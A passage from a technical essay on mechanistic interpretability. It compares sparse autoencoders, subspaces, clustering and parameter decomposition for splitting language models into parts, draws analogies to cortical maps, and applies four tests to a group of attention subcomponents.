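His other main argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program might explicitly represent how knights move, but another part of the program would then have to read and apply that representation. If that part also needed an explicit rule, the explanation would never end. Eventually some part must behave correctly without reading a rule, and the program's knowledge is then tacit. Smith suggests that circuits may come first and that features may sometimes be their by-products.

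The strongest evidence on the other side is that researchers have found many single directions that change a model's behaviour predictably. One commenter pointed out that existing methods can't tell a network without such features from one whose features people can't interpret. Smith replied that a structure with a clear function that isn't a single direction would count as evidence against the hypothesis, and cited the weekday circles. A defender can widen the definition of a feature to include circles, but Smith warns that a vague hypothesis is hard to refute. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have said the hypothesis "is wrong", though he still values SAEs as tools for exploration.

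If Smith is right about tacit knowledge, a group of latents could pass all four tests and still leave out much of the computation. Researchers would have to look for parts in the weights as well as in the activations.

### What each method assumes

Researchers who split a network have to decide what kind of thing a part is. The four main approaches make different choices:

| Approach | A part is | Main assumption | What affects the borders |
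|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | One direction | Few parts are active at once, and they add up | Dictionary size, penalty and training text |
| Multi-dimensional subspaces | Several directions that belong together | Different subspaces hold separate variables | The test of separateness and the number of dimensions |
| Clusters | A set of units or latents | Each member belongs to one set | The measure of similarity and the number of sets |
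| Parameter decomposition | A piece of the weights | Few pieces are needed for any one input | The penalties, and any later clustering |

A subspace can hold a whole circle, so it suits weekdays or orientations better than single latents do. But it describes what the network represents, not how the network computes with it. Clusters can include parts of any shape, but most clustering algorithms put each latent in only one group. Both approaches often start from SAE latents, in which case they inherit any errors in the SAE.

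### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids this starting point. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, put all the weights of a network into one long list, θ, and look for components *P*<sub>c</sub> that add up to it:

$$\theta = \sum_c P_c.$$

Countless sets of components would satisfy this equation, so they add two requirements. The network should need as few components as possible for any one input, and each component should be simple, meaning it involves few layers and few directions. In their example, the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue could be spread over many units in several layers and still form one component. Removing that component should change the output when the network uses the fact, and not otherwise.

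The first version of the method estimates how much each component matters for an input, runs the network with only the most important ones, and trains them to reproduce the original output. In one test, a small network with 50 units had learned to compute 100 simple functions. The method found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of another function. The method was impractical for large models because every component took as much memory as the whole network. The researcher also had to guess how many components an input would need.

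Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the pieces smaller. They split each weight matrix *W* into subcomponents that read one direction, *v*<sub>c</sub>, and write one direction, *u*<sub>c</sub>:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

A small helper network predicts the causal importance *g*<sub>c</sub> of each subcomponent for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

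$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where *r*<sub>c</sub> is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on. One with an importance of 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. Training keeps the output close to the original while pushing the importance values towards zero, so a subcomponent can get a low value only if changing its strength does little harm.

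This rule discourages the method from cutting a continuous representation into ever smaller pieces. Suppose a layer simply passes on the plane that contains the weekday circle. An SAE could divide the circle into eight latents. If a parameter decomposition used eight pieces, each copying one of eight directions spread evenly over half a turn, together they would give

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} v_i v_i^\top = 4I,$$

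where *I* copies every vector in the plane exactly. The pieces would make the output four times too large. To add up to the real weights, each would have to work at a quarter of full strength, and then no single piece could produce the right output alone. The method could keep all eight at full strength and add a correcting piece, but the random changes in strength would spoil the output. Two perpendicular pieces at full strength copy every vector correctly, so using eight gains nothing.

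The example also shows a limit of the method. If all directions in the plane are equally common, any two perpendicular pieces work equally well, so the choice of pieces is arbitrary even though the plane itself is a property of the network. A researcher has to combine subcomponents to recover the plane, and Bushnaq and colleagues left the problem of how to cluster them to later work.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) applied the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They added an adversary that searches for the most damaging strengths that the importance values allow, and a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often. They also introduced a clustering method, but rarely needed it to interpret the subcomponents. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and each token position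 needed 205 of them on average.

They repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. The number in use stayed about the same, whereas the transcoders they tested used more latents when they had larger dictionaries. This is encouraging for the test of agreement, but the four runs could have used similar numbers of subcomponents without finding the same ones.

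The method also found parts that cross the designer's divisions. Query and key subcomponents together help decide which earlier tokens the model attends to. One such pair makes several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the pair's joint contribution eliminated most of this attention in all of those heads. This supports Sharkey and colleagues' view that a head is not a natural part.

The decomposition is still far from a complete account of the model. With every subcomponent fully on, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82 per cent of its training. With only the subcomponents whose importance was above zero, it did as well as the original had after about 12 per cent. The adversary also did much more damage when it had longer to search. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps but 25.3 after 160. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey think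 complete resistance to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable, but the result means that "unimportant" subcomponents are unimportant only under fairly mild tests.

In a discussion below the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers also acknowledged that the method will have trouble telling circuits apart if many of them in one layer are active at every position in every text.

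There is a little evidence that single subcomponents are useful for editing a model. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, an exploratory hackathon project on the same model, reports better results with training limited to the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German.

Parameter decomposition may also help define the word "feature", which Sharkey and colleagues report has no satisfactory formal definition. Haueis and Margulies argue that a vague term can be useful while researchers are still exploring, but that a successful concept must be anchored in some important property. Braun and colleagues suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. This definition doesn't rely on human interpretation, but it is only as reliable as the method used to find the mechanisms.

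### Several maps on the same tissue

A network may also have order that no division into parts would capture, as Swindale proposed for the cortex. A cell in the visual cortex responds best to one combination of position, orientation, direction of motion and eye, but its preferred orientation is usually the same for both eyes. Researchers can therefore draw a separate map for each property and lay the maps over one another. The maps don't need the same period or a common border, because each cell has a place in all of them.

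Swindale thought the whole cortex might work this way. The concept of a grandmother, for instance, could lie where maps of sex, age and relatedness meet at "female", "aged" and "strongly related". He suggested that the overlaid maps store knowledge about which combinations occur. When experimenters raised kittens that never saw certain combinations, such as vertical bars in the left eye, the columns stopped representing them.

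The counterpart in a network would be to describe each feature by its value on several variables, without assigning it to a module. This is easiest if the response of feature *i* to two variables, *s* and *t*, is a product:

$$r_i(s,t) = f_i(s)\,g_i(t).$$

The preferred value of *s* is then the same for every *t*. For example, InceptionV1's colour-contrast detectors could each have a hue and an orientation. Dividing them by either property would separate detectors that share the other. A feature that responded to the past tense in English but to the future tense in French would not fit the equation, and a researcher would have to describe tense and language together.

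A rule that describes a family of features only labels them unless it also predicts something else about them. For curve detectors, the rule predicts the weights, which rotate with each detector's preferred orientation. For a language model, researchers could estimate the rule from some features in a family and check whether it predicts the weights or effects of the others.

Swindale's point about stored information suggests how much regularity to expect. He compared the cortex to DNA as well as to a computer's memory. Protein-coding stretches of DNA are irregular, and biologists at the time thought the regularly repeating stretches were useless or had only a minor role in regulation. An anatomist who looked for repeating patterns in DNA would pick out the least informative parts.

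Trained weights are stored information too, and a transformer separates the storage from what is stored more clearly than the cortex does. Its blocks have the same design, like the chips on a memory board, but training fills them differently. In the decomposition by Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, each of the four layers had 9,728 subcomponents available. The first layer used 3,709 of them, the second 848, the third 1,943 and the last 3,472. The method's penalties affect these counts, but they applied to every layer.

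However, Swindale's argument assumes that storage is efficient, and training does not guarantee this. For example, the network that learned addition twice stored the same operation in two places. Training also produces repetition where the data are repetitive, as in the fully connected image network that learned similar edge filters at many positions. Swindale explained the regularity of the visual cortex in much the same way, adding that natural scenes have similar statistics at different magnifications. In hearing, pitch takes the place of position, but sounds at different pitches carry different kinds of information, and the maps in the auditory cortex are less regular.

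For language models, this reasoning predicts repeated structure where the same rule applies in many settings, and much less where the model has to memorise unrelated facts. It doesn't predict whether the parts have borders. Genes differ in length and content, yet a cell can still read them separately. So if the parts of a network have irregular contents, that is evidence against repetition, but it doesn't count against the parts being modules.

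### Applying the four tests to one group

A small group of subcomponents in the decomposed language model shows how the tests work in practice. One query subcomponent in the second layer responds to linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "exists". It works with two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and another that responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Together they make the model attend from the verb to the earlier word in phrases such as "it is unusual" and "there is a problem".

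Whether the group is complete depends on how the researcher defines the property. If the property's values are "it", "there" and "here", the two key subcomponents cover all of them, although each value doesn't have its own subcomponent. If the property is the subject of a linking verb, the group is incomplete, because neither key subcomponent covers "she" or "they".

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey do not report a second copy of the group, such as one for another language or type of verb. The subcomponents act in two attention heads, strongly in one and weakly in the other, but they form a single set. The group has therefore not passed the test of repetition.

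The evidence for a border is mixed. The group doesn't divide cleanly inside, since both key subcomponents respond to "it" and one responds in cases that the other misses. At the group's outer edge, the verb subcomponent is usually important after "it" or "there" and usually unimportant after "she" or "they". However, the method pushes importance values towards zero, which could make a gradual change look like a sharp border. The verb subcomponent's activation, which measures how strongly it responds before later steps act on that response, stays high for most linking verbs, including those after "she".

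The two measures therefore put the verb's border in different places, which is a problem for the test of agreement. We should expect some disagreement, because a query matters only if a matching key is present. A stronger test would switch off the whole group and measure how the model's predictions change for a range of subjects, including intermediate cases such as "this" and "that". Researchers would also need to find the same group in the runs with more or fewer subcomponents.

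If the effect dropped sharply at the same place in all these comparisons, the group would be a module. To resemble a hypercolumn, it would also have to be complete and repeated. If the effect faded gradually from "it" through "this" to "she", and the order stayed the same across runs, researchers should report a graded region and avoid counting its parts. The curve detectors already fit that description. If both the border and the order changed with the method, there would be no unit to report. The present evidence supports calling the three subcomponents a group with a recognisable function, but not a module.
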